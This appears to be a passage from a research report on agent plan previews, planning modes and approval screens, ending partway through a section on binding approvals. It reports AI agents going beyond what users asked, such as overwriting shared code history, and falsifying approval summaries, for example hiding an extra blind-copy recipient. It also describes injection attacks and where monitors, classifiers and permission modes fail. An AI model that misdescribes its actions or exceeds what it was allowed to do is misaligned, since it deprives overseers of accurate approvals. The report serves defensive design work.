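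Designers still have to choose the words carefully. In one of Cloudscape's examples, an agent is waiting for permission to list some proposed code changes, and the next step listed is "Read the open pull requests". "Read" could mean that the step has finished or that it hasn't started. An icon may make this clear on screen, but "Will read" would be clear to everyone.

The evidence that people need this separation is indirect. The early research for Plover supports keeping two versions of a plan apart, but it doesn't show that people understand the difference between a proposed step and an authorised one. Extra styles and labels also take up space, so a 50-step graph with a status on every box may be too crowded to read.

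### Showing unknown effects

A designer may not know everything that a tool does. The archive tool in the storage example might send folder names to an outside company, and its code may be private or run on that company's server. If the display lists only known effects, readers may assume that a tool without a warning is safe. The box should also name specific unknowns, such as "Unknown: whether the archive company keeps folder names".

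But warnings become easy to ignore when there are too many. Software that analyses a tool's code can remove some of the uncertainty, but it has to cover everything the code might do, so it may flag effects that would never occur in this task. A designer could show unknown effects more prominently for steps that delete, pay or share something, and put the rest in an expandable list. No user study has established which effects should be prominent and which should go in the list.

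### Previews that change nothing

People expect to be able to look at a plan safely, so opening it, expanding a box or running a simulation should change nothing outside the display. OWASP (2025) lists "human-agent trust exploitation" among the ten most critical security risks for agents. Velida, in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, quotes OWASP's advice under the heading "Separate Preview from Effect", which is to "block any network or state-changing calls during preview context" and show the expected side effects.

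A person may trigger an action while believing that they are only inspecting it. *OWASP ASI09*, a summary of this risk by the security company PointGuard AI, calls this "consent laundering". It could happen through a webhook, which is an automatic message from one system to another. If opening the storage plan sent a webhook that started the copying, the user would have begun the task without choosing to. The training company SecureFlag lists webhooks among the effects that a preview must not have.

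Blocking network calls goes further than blocking changes, because a call can disclose information without altering anything. Velida describes a personal health app whose agent has 12 tools, all read-only, and regards every interaction with it as effectively a preview. However, the tools fetch records over a network, and the agent passes health data to an Anthropic model. The app therefore follows OWASP's advice about changing data but not, if read literally, its advice about network calls.

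A small open-source project lets users preview instructions written for a language model. The preview works with files on the user's computer, but an optional feature that tidies the text can send it to an outside provider. The project's *Render Preview Security Note* warns that this text could contain sensitive instructions, and that users could mistake the tidied version for approved content.

Downs suggests making the boundary visible in government services. One mock-up shows a private planning chat, with a notice that conversations stay on the user's device, and a separate chat with a notice that GOV.UK will receive the conversations. The design would help only if the software actually kept the private conversations on the device, since a private-looking chat that sent data elsewhere would be worse than one with no notice.

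A strict preview can't fetch current information, so the storage display could not check how much room remains in the archive. To address this, the agent can collect the facts beforehand, using its ordinary permission to read, and the preview can work from a saved copy that shows when they were collected. A simulation can similarly use copied folder records, without the passwords needed to reach the real ones. Both the preview and the simulation can be wrong if the real folders change after the copy is made.

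### Labelling buttons with the effect they permit

A button at the bottom of a display often turns it into an approval screen. Yocco's example shows a plan for a traveller whose flight has been cancelled. The agent proposes to cancel the old booking, book another flight, tell the hotel about a late arrival, and email the new itinerary to the traveller and an assistant. The buttons are "Proceed with this Plan", "Edit Plan" and "Handle it Myself". Pressing the first authorises all four steps directly from the preview.

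Cloudscape also puts the button beside the description, but most of its dialogs concern one tool, command or action. A title such as "Approve deployment to production?" makes the effect clear. For tools that the agent may use repeatedly, a menu offers "Allow this time", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". The button beside it is labelled "Allow" even when the user has selected "Always allow", which gives permission for every future conversation. "Always allow this tool" would be a more accurate label for that choice.

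To prevent accidental approval, Cloudscape's guidance advises designers not to preselect the approve button for risky operations, since a stray press of the Enter key could confirm one. It also requires the person to type a confirmation phrase before an action that would irreversibly delete a single resource. Cloudscape reports no user tests of these recommendations.

The separate preview and start options in Downs's mock-ups make it easier to look without committing. But a button beside the details lets people decide while they can still see what they are approving, and people may simply click through an extra screen. Finding out which arrangement works better would require testing both with users.

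In either design, a button is hard to label accurately when the plan has several effects. "Cancel flight, buy new ticket, notify hotel and email itinerary" is too long for most buttons. A designer can use several buttons, which adds work for the user, or one button with a short label and the effects listed immediately above it, though some people will not read the list.

Two of Yocco's suggested measures of success would not reveal whether people had read the plan. The first is that users accept more than 85% of plans without editing them. A team could reach this target because its plans were good or because users approved everything. The second is a correlation above 0.8 between the agent's confidence and users' acceptance. Neither measure depends on whether the plan was correct, so people who followed a meaningless confidence score would produce a high correlation. Yocco also suggests asking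 test participants to list the plan's steps 10 seconds after it disappears, but a traveller could remember all four steps and still not know which of them the button would permit.

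## Does a planning mode stop an agent from acting?

A planning mode stops an agent from acting only to the extent that something outside the language model enforces it. Some products block the tools that edit files but still let the agent act through other commands or web requests, while others only instruct the model not to act.

Most planning modes are in coding agents, which edit a developer's files and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system, such as one to delete a folder). In January, for example, GitHub (2026) added a mode to its Copilot CLI in which the agent asks questions and drafts a plan before it writes any code. Developers have four main ways to restrict an agent to planning, from weakest to strongest: an instruction in the prompt, a tool list without writing tools, a permission check on each tool call, and an operating-system sandbox.

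The biggest difference is between instructions and the other controls. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) describes instructions as advisory, and permission rules and sandboxes as enforced. Soldani thinks confusing the two kinds is the most common reason people lose control of an agent.

### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest planning mode adds an instruction not to change anything and relies on the model to follow it. The model's tools still work, so it can make changes if it misunderstands the request or follows instructions in a malicious file.

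Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seems to have worked this way in December 2025. The blog post *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) reports that the software sent the model an instruction that it "MUST NOT make any edits" except to the plan file, followed by repeated reminders. The writing tools remained available to the model, and the post's author found no other enforcement. However, the author normally ran Claude Code with every permission granted. The current version still doesn't enforce planning in some sessions of that kind, so the product may have changed less since then than the post suggests.

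According to *Plan Mode Mechanics* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's Codex also relies on its prompt to prevent file changes during planning. An early 2026 version of that prompt, *plan prompt (#9975)*, shows how hard it is to define planning in words. It forbids actions that change the project but allows tests and builds that write to caches or output folders, provided they don't change files under version control. A build runs the project's own scripts, which could also download software or contact a server. A badly configured test could write to a real database.

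Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* classifies builds and installations as commands that modify state, which the company's agent is not allowed to run while planning. Two products can therefore both be described as planning without making changes, even though one allows a build command that the other blocks.

### A tool list without writing tools

The software can instead omit write tools from the list it gives the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, came to work this way.

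OpenDev originally had a planning mode that the agent entered with one tool and left with another. It used two more tools to create and edit the plan. Sometimes the agent failed to leave the mode, and the whole system stayed read-only until a person intervened.

Bui replaced the mode with a separate agent called the Planner. The main agent starts the Planner with reading tools and a planning prompt. The Planner explores the code and saves a plan that includes the files to change, the risks and how to verify the result. The main agent then shows the plan to the user, who approves it or asks for a revision.

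This design has no mode in which the agent can get stuck. The Planner can also run alongside other agents, and the model has one planning tool instead of four. These lessons from building the system explain the choice, but they don't measure how much safer the design is.

The restriction applies only to the Planner. The main agent keeps all its tools throughout, so the Planner's short tool list can't stop it from editing without calling the Planner or before the user has answered. In those cases, OpenDev has to rely on other protections, including a separate approval system that checks actions as they run.

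Read-only tools can still disclose information, for instance if the storage agent puts a folder's name in a web address. A list of allowed tools that includes a general shell tool restricts very little, because that tool can delete a folder as well as read it.

The Planner also has to save its plan, so even a "read-only" planner needs permission to write one file. A tool list can include or exclude a writing tool, but it can't limit the tool to a particular folder. The software has to check each call to enforce that limit.

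### A permission check on each call

A permission check applies the execution gate to planning. Google's *Plan Mode* describes such a check in Gemini CLI, the company's terminal agent. During planning, the agent can use its writing tools only on Markdown files in the plans folder. It needs explicit confirmation to fetch a web page.

Google's documentation attaches no such condition to web searches, although the text of a search also leaves the user's computer. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026), Google's announcement of the feature, claims that an extension can use the mode to carry out research "with zero risk". The risk of accidental edits may be close to zero, but a search that includes a client's name still discloses that name.

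Users can also weaken the check without noticing. In Gemini CLI, a permission rule that names no modes applies in every mode, including planning. A developer who allows a test command with such a rule therefore allows it during planning too.

Claude Code now has a similar check. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, the software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Shell commands go to a classifier, a second model that reviews actions in place of a person. If the classifier is unavailable or the user has turned it off for planning, the software asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

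By default, the classifier allows read-only web requests and lets Claude install software packages that the project already lists. Installing a package can run scripts written by its author, so it can do much more than fetch files. The classifier is also meant to block requests that send out sensitive data, so it has to detect when an apparently harmless request would reveal such data. Claude is still instructed to make no changes while it plans, but for commands the classifier allows, that instruction may be the only barrier.

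Claude Code doesn't enforce planning if a user starts a terminal session with its "bypass permissions" mode available, even if the user has only added the mode to the menu and never switched it on. That mode skips almost all prompts. In such a session, any edit or command the agent attempts will usually run without a prompt. The same user would still have the protection in the chat panel of the VS Code editor.

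A check can also cover too few tools. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the software in xAI's coding agent rejects every edit except those to the plan file, but shell commands follow the session's ordinary permissions. If the storage agent ran there with the "always-approve" setting on, it could delete all 12 folders with a shell command while its plan was still waiting for an answer. The block on edits also wouldn't apply to any helper agents it started.

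### An operating-system sandbox

A sandbox closes that gap because the operating system limits which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network, whatever the agent asks for. If a folder is read-only, neither a shell command nor an editing tool can write to it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex. The sandbox sets what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. By default, the agent has no network access and can write only in its workspace, usually the current project.

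Under that default, the sandbox would still let Codex edit the project's files if it ignored its planning prompt, because those files are inside the workspace. OpenAI therefore advises people who want a plan without changes to switch to a read-only mode with a separate command, `/permissions`. In that mode, the agent may be unable to run tests that need to save temporary files, so it could miss a problem that a test would have revealed.

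A local sandbox can't control what an agent does through a service that runs on another company's computers, such as a calendar or an issue tracker. Codex can ask for approval before using a service's tools if they "advertise side effects", but this depends on the service describing its tools accurately.

Claude Code also offers a sandbox for shell commands. By default, the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox, and an existing permission rule may approve the retry without a prompt to the user. A stricter setting turns these retries off.

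### What accepting a plan changes

A planning mode ends when the user accepts the plan. In Claude Code, the same choice also sets how much the agent may do without asking. The approval prompt offers two ways to accept and one way to refuse:

- "Yes, and use auto mode" starts the work with the classifier reviewing actions.
- "Yes, manually approve edits" starts the work but asks the user about each edit.
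- "No, keep planning" leaves the agent in planning mode.

If auto mode is unavailable, the first option becomes "Yes, auto-accept edits". If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option switches to that mode, with no further prompts.

The wording makes the switch clear, but is less clear about how much it allows. "Auto-accept edits" also covers several shell commands in the working folder, including those that move and delete files, with some exceptions. If the 12 unused folders were in that folder, the storage agent could probably delete them without asking. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. "Auto-accept edits" sounds narrower than auto mode, but it could therefore allow a deletion that auto mode would block.

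The new setting also applies to the session, not just to the plan. If the user accepts the storage plan and later asks the agent to tidy a different set of files, the agent keeps the wider permission unless the user changes it.

A user can also approve a plan by mistake. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab normally switches to the next permission mode, which is one way to leave planning mode. At the approval prompt, the same keys approve the plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, users who want to leave without approving should press Escape first.

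Gemini CLI combines the two decisions similarly. Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools* explains that approving a plan switches the session to manual or automatic acceptance of edits, whichever the user chooses. Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users in June 2026, so its audience is now smaller.

When Gemini CLI runs without a person present, for example in an automated script, it approves the plan itself and then switches to "YOLO mode", in which the agent carries out the steps without asking. A log could correctly show that the plan was approved even though nobody had read it.

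Permissions can also widen before the user accepts the plan. If a Gemini CLI user gives a tool lasting approval while the agent is planning, that approval applies in every mode, though approvals given in other modes don't carry over to planning. Someone who allows a tool because the agent is only planning may therefore also allow it for carrying out the plan.

Codex appears to separate approving a plan from granting permissions. A Real Python tutorial shows two choices after a plan, "Yes, implement this plan" and "No, stay in Plan mode", and neither mentions permissions. Vaughan's *Dynamic Session Control in Codex CLI* (2026) lists planning and permissions among five controls that work independently. But Vaughan's other article describes a "Pair" mode that prompts the user about every change and an "Execute" mode that doesn't, which links permissions to the mode. A user should check the permission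 setting instead of inferring it from the mode.

| Product | What enforces planning | What acceptance changes | Are later steps checked again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A permission check, or only the prompt in terminal sessions with bypass available | Ends planning and switches to the permission mode named in the option | By the user for each edit, by the classifier for most riskier actions, or hardly at all, depending on the option |
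| Gemini CLI | A permission check | Ends planning and switches to manual or automatic edits, or to YOLO mode if no user is present | By the user for each edit in manual mode; edits run unasked in automatic mode, and everything does in YOLO mode |
| Codex | The prompt, plus whichever sandbox the user has chosen | Starts the work; permissions have their own control | According to the sandbox and approval policy already in force |
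| xAI's agent | A check on editing tools only | Unlocks editing under the permissions the session already had | According to those permissions |

### Why vendors join the two decisions

The main reason is to interrupt people less. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the older default, which asked for approval of every file change and shell command, was safe but kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. Some responded by turning off permission checks entirely, and Anthropic presents auto mode as a safer alternative to that.

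This is a reason to have auto mode, but it doesn't by itself explain why the choice should appear on the plan's approval screen. Training material from Anthropic comes closer, describing an engineer who revises and approves a plan, after which Claude applies each change without asking for permission and people review the finished work. It recommends this for routine tasks that have good tests and where the possible damage is limited.

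Combining the decisions is easiest to justify when the realistic alternative is no checks at all. People who face constant prompts may also stop reading them. For many Claude Code users, accepting a plan no longer gives the agent more freedom than it had at the start of the session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026 and later extended it, so those users return to the mode they were in before planning. Accepting a plan changes more for someone who deliberately began in manual mode.

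The drawback is that agreeing with a plan and deciding how closely to supervise its execution are separate judgements. In He and colleagues' experiment, a user could reasonably have accepted the sound plan for the Japan trip and still wanted to see the itinerary before the agent booked it.

### Choosing permissions in a second step

A product can treat accepting a plan as agreement on a direction and leave permissions for a second decision. Happier, an app for working with several coding agents, has moved towards this. Older versions listed "plan" among the permission settings, but current versions make it a separate session mode and use permissions to control approvals and safety limits.

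For the storage task, the first button might be "Use this plan". Pressing it would save version 3 of the plan as the agreed version, and every step that needed approval would still need it. A second screen would then ask how the agent should proceed:

- ask before each copy and each deletion
- copy without asking, but ask before each deletion
- copy and delete these 12 folders without asking

The second option could be preselected, since the copies are easy to undo. The choice would end with the task, so it would not cover the user's next request.

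The extra screen takes time, and people in a hurry may pick the broadest option to get past it. Claude Code's combined menu has an advantage because it makes the user choose a level of supervision and names that level on the button. Users can easily forget a separate control. If a Codex user set full access an hour ago, choosing "Yes, implement this plan" will start the work with full access, even though the button changes no permissions.

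The acceptance screen should therefore show the permissions that will apply once work begins. In xAI's agent, for example, the status line reads "plan approval" during review, and the "auto" or "always-approve" label returns only when planning ends. Quitting the review also ends planning, so a user who quits to reject the plan returns to a session in which the agent can edit files again, possibly without asking.

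## What should an approval screen show?

An approval screen should show the exact action that will run, the user's own instruction, and any earlier steps that change what the action would do. Software outside the agent should supply all of this, because an agent that has made a mistake or followed hostile instructions may misdescribe its next action. Most of the evidence for these recommendations comes from simulated approvers and language models, and the main evidence on people is a study of 80 volunteers.

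### Screens written by the agent

Suppose the storage agent reaches its deletion step and the gate holds the call. The user might read a summary that the agent wrote, such as "Delete the 12 folders already copied to the archive". If the call names 13 folders, the user can't tell from the summary that there is an extra one. With trusted rendering, trusted code instead builds the screen from the tool call, so the screen lists all 13 folders.

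The idea comes from digital signatures, where engineers call it "what you see is what you sign". The document on the signer's screen must match the document that the signature covers. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies it to agents under the name "consent integrity", which has four conditions:

- Trusted code works out what to show from the action, ignoring the agent's description.
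- The screen reveals the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will permanently destroy.
- The agent cannot draw on the screen, cover it or answer in the person's place.
- No other action can run under the approval.

Weng explains why an approval screen is harder to build for an agent than for a hardware wallet, a small device with its own display for confirming payments. The wallet's display is separate from the computer that an attacker might control, whereas an agent usually writes its own summary. A payment is also easy to understand, but an agent's action may be an obscure command that trusted code has to translate.

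Researchers have falsified the approval text that agents write in released products. According to Weng, the vendors who received the report classed the problem as outside their current threat models.

### The Agent Step-Up card

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an execution gate called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which shows an approval card on the user's phone. In their main example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes everything about the email except that copy. But the title of the ASU card names both recipients, and a note below it warns that there are two.

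The card follows six rules:

- **Values have types.** The card puts text in quotation marks and labels each value's type, so that two different actions cannot produce the same card.
- **Every target appears in the title.** Targets include recipients, accounts, web addresses and file paths. The gate also checks whether each recipient is new.
- **Hidden characters become visible.** The card replaces them with codes, reduces long blank stretches to a marker with a count, and cuts long values short with a warning and a button to expand them.
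- **The agent's labels stay separate.** An agent may choose the names of some arguments. The card lists these in their own section with the prefix "arg.", so they don't look like labels from the gate.
- **Embedded code gets a warning.** This applies to any command that contains a small program of its own.
- **The agent's explanation is marked untrusted.** It starts out collapsed, and the user can open it.

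ASU would produce 12 cards for the storage agent's 12 delete calls, each showing one path, unless the delete tool accepted a list. One card would name the tax folder.

A shorter card would be quicker to read but would hide some changes. Kodathala and colleagues tested one that showed only the payee and amount, as some banking apps do. With a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks details, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short card and 6% with the full card, because the short card left out things like an extra recipient or the body of an email.

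A web page can label a button "Save" when pressing it sends a payment. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a card for browser agents that ignores the page's labels and takes the destination, recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It also shows whether each value came from the user's request or from the page. The card appears in the browser's own frame, where a web page cannot draw, and the default answer is no.

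In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded at least 68% of the time without the card, whichever language model was tested. With the card, no attacks succeeded and agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. Because the approvers were simulated, this result shows that the card contained enough information to refuse every attack, but doesn't predict how often people would refuse.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

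Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors as automated approvers, which is the classifier's role in Claude Code. Each model read a user's request and one proposed action, then decided whether to allow the action. Of the 34 actions, 23 were attacks that departed from the request and 11 were harmless but looked a little suspicious, such as a large payment that the user had asked for.

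The models refused 30% of the attacks with only the agent's description and 98% with the ASU card. Every model improved, from between 13% and 52% to at least 90%. In the blind-copy example, all 15 models approved the action when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the card. One had approved it because "The action matches the user's request exactly".

Part of this improvement came from the test's design. Some of the agent's descriptions were identical for an attack and a harmless action, so no approver could have used them to tell the two apart. For example, the models never caught a hidden recipient from the description but always caught one on the card. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses from the description, because the agent had copied the suspicious address into it. So the models could often spot a problem when the text they were shown contained it.

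They did worst with the card when the attacker had replaced a value with a plausible one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They refused 88% of these calls. A card could help by placing the value from the user's request beside the value in the call and marking the difference, but the ASU card doesn't do this.

The card also led the models to wrongly refuse 16% of the harmless actions, whereas they refused none when they read the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, the test used placeholder text in emails and files, and this text appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the 103 wrongful refusals, 88 gave the placeholder as a reason. Leaving those out reduces the rate to about 2%.

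The placeholders don't explain the improvement in catching attacks. Only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of attacks mentioned them, and the catch rate would still be 0.92 if all 81 were counted as misses. But a real deployment could have a milder version of the same problem, because a more detailed card gives an approver more to object to.

### When the approver believes the agent

The ASU card still includes the agent's explanation, so an approver can ignore the facts and believe the explanation. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile text tries to redirect an agent. The agent claimed to be carrying out the user's next step but requested the attacker's. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

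| Simulated approver | Card written by the agent | ASU card | ASU card without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the displayed action with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Trusts the agent's words whenever they are visible | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

For the trusting approver, the ASU card was no better than the agent's own card until the researchers removed the explanation. They programmed this approver to believe the agent, so the result follows from that assumption and is not evidence about people. Some people do behave this way, such as the Magentic-UI participant who believed the agent's log over the browser, but nobody has measured how common this is with approval cards.

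The 15 language models behaved differently. Removing the explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of them.

According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic nevertheless shows Claude Code's classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Performance fell when the company added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls at the same time, so the messages may not have caused the whole drop.

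The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An approver therefore needs the user's request to judge an action, but may do better without the agent's justification. People might have more use for an explanation than a classifier does, for instance to learn why the agent chose these 12 folders. Keeping the explanation collapsed is a reasonable compromise, though no study has tested it on people.

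Even without the agent's words, the classifier makes mistakes. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

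*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 papers and open-source systems and also looks at commercial agents. It finds that commercial agents tend to offer AI approvers as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control these approvers.

### When the exact action tells the reviewer little

A screen can show the true command and still leave people unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

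Trusted code can look inside the script. Weng's prototype does this and also decodes commands that an attacker has disguised. If it still can't work out what an action would do, it labels the action "uninspectable" and asks the user.

Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary tools. It flagged 1,197 of them (90%), but identified a specific danger in only 405 and labelled the other 792 uninspectable. The remaining 133 ran without a warning, and all of them used programs on its list of trusted tools.

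Because of this caution, the prototype labelled 87% of a second collection of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable. People would probably ignore a label that appeared so often. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce these warnings but let more misuse through.

Tools with a narrow purpose are easier to display. "Delete this folder" has a fairly clear effect, while "run this script" could do almost anything. A developer can improve the approval screen by giving the agent a dedicated delete tool instead of a general command line. The approval system must still be cautious with unfamiliar tools. ASU, for example, always asks about tools whose arguments nobody has described to it.

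### A permitted step that breaks the instruction

An action can also be exact, easy to understand and still misleading, because what makes it harmful happened earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The task then goes wrong in three steps:

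1. The agent reads a note from a vendor. It may read such notes, but this one contains hostile instructions.
2. Following those instructions, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Nothing has left the user's system yet.
3. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The agent may send email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

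Sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user had ruled out. A card like ASU's would correctly identify the auditor and the file but not show where the file's contents came from, so a reviewer who saw only that card would have no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger for this problem. It quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action beside the history of the file. Just above the buttons, it explains the combined effect by stating that "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer has to compare this effect with the instruction, as the screen doesn't label it a violation, and can open the log entries that support each claim.

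### What the volunteers approved

Hossain and colleagues compared the ledger with three other screens. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about unsafe requests. The unsafe approval rate is the share of requests that broke the user's instructions and that reviewers approved anyway.

| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
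|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | The description and the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's instruction and every earlier step, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

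Unsafe approvals fell with each screen, much more than legitimate approvals did. The gap between the two rates grew from about 37 percentage points with the conventional prompt to 62 with the ledger, so greater caution alone can't explain the drop in unsafe approvals.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log lowered unsafe approvals by 22.5 points compared with the conventional prompt. But it added both the user's instruction and the history of earlier steps, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The first two screens didn't show the instruction, which may explain many of the mistakes volunteers made with them.

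The benefit of reorganising the same facts is much less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 points (the 95% credible interval).

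The interval is wide because each screen had only 20 users. Twelve decisions by one careless person provide less information than one decision each by 12 people. The researchers also didn't preregister their analysis, and they describe it as exploratory.

The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, though with so few requests, the lack of improvement could also be chance. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

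People showed some signs of understanding the ledger better. They answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the log and 57.1% for the conventional prompt, though the difference between the ledger and the log was again too uncertain to rule out no effect. Their confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. By contrast, the improved Magentic-UI interface made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

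### How well the monitor found violations

All the statements that volunteers read about consequences were correct. In a real product, software would have to produce them. The ledger uses a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files came from which. If the agent writes a file after reading several others, the monitor assumes that the new file may contain data from all of them. In symbols, if L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent makes z′ from z₁ to zₖ, then

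L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

This rule sometimes links a file to data it doesn't contain, but it won't silently drop a link to sensitive data. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

In a test on 120 unsafe actions, the monitor identified 107 as violations (89.2%), missed seven and marked six as unknown. It wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions and marked two as unknown. It found 38 of 40 violations visible in the action itself, but only 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. The researchers then removed or weakened parts of the monitor to see how each change affected detection of violations that depended on earlier steps.

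| Version of the monitor | Violations found, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| No record of which file came from which | 48 | 6 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| No comparison with the user's instruction | 30 | 15 |
| Some events missing from the log | 51 | 8 |
| Attacks designed to avoid detection | 60 | 5 |

The version that ignored the user's instruction missed more violations and raised more false alerts, because it could only warn about actions that seem sensitive in general. Anthropic similarly found that its classifier needed the user's messages.

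The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with agents based on two small language models, using the monitor to block both violations and unknowns. The number of runs with unsafe effects fell from 52 to six out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to seven for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But when some events were missing from the log, blocking every unknown reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Sending unknowns to a person, with a note about what is missing, could let agents complete more of these tasks.

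All of these cases came from 24 pairs of templates written by the researchers, so the results may not carry over to a real company's files and tools. The most important untested problem is monitor error. If the monitor misses a link between two files, the reviewer will read a tidy statement of consequences that leaves out the problem, and may trust it more than a plain log. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice deliberately incorrect statements.

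### A screen for the storage task

Suppose the user had asked the storage agent to "free up space, but keep anything I might need for an audit". The approval screen for the deletion could contain:

- the user's request, word for word
- the exact action, "permanently delete", with the full path of every folder
- the relevant history, "The agent chose these folders by date of last use and did not open them"
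- anything unknown, such as whether the archive copies will open
- the agent's explanation, collapsed and marked as unverified

The evidence is strongest for including the exact action and the user's request. Evidence for including the history comes mainly from the ledger study, where it appeared together with the instruction. The screen should include only the steps that affect this action, since people took longest to review a complete log.

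The screen could also let the user change the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people approve an action, reject it or edit its arguments. With an edit option, the owner could remove the tax folder and approve the rest. The gate would have to check the edited call and use it instead of the original.

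A fuller screen takes more time and effort. Volunteers spent about 17 seconds longer on each decision with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, roughly twice as long. They also rated their workload at 43 out of 100, compared with 27. The extra time and effort may be acceptable for a permanent deletion but not for every folder the agent reads. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, so organising the facts offset a small part of the time added by the extra information.

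### What a truthful screen cannot prevent

Showing accurate information on an approval screen doesn't ensure that people read it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The prompt displayed the command openly, yet only 13.6% of testers refused it. The company's automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

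The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than they would with their own files. Anthropic also used the results to support making its automated approver the default. Even so, 86% is a high approval rate for a command meant to look dangerous. Refusals became rarer as the testers saw more prompts.

In the ledger study, volunteers with the conventional prompt did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which may have kept them alert. In everyday use, where almost every request is harmless, people would probably approve more than the 24.2% of unsafe requests that volunteers with the ledger approved.

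A screen also cannot protect against actions that never reach it. In the AgentDojo test, 3% of attacks succeeded when the simulated approver compared the ASU card with the task, and all of them used actions that the gate allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. Even a user who reads a screen correctly can approve something harmful, perhaps because they have forgotten that an old folder contains their only copy of a tax record.

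## How is an approval tied to exactly what runs?

An execution gate can tie an approval to one action by computing a short fingerprint of the tool call, having the approver sign that fingerprint, and refusing to run any call that doesn't match it. This link, called binding, stops anyone from changing the action after the approval, but it can't stop an approved command from having effects that aren't stated in its text.

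### Binding step by step

ASU, the gate that Kodathala and colleagues built, produces the approval card and also ties the approval to what runs. Suppose the storage agent's delete tool accepts a list, and the agent asks to delete all 12 archived folders in one call.

1. The gate puts the call in a standard form. An agent can write the same request in several ways, for instance with the arguments in a different order or with a shortened path to a folder. The gate writes out every path in full, puts the fields in a fixed order, and adds details such as the user, the session and an expiry time.
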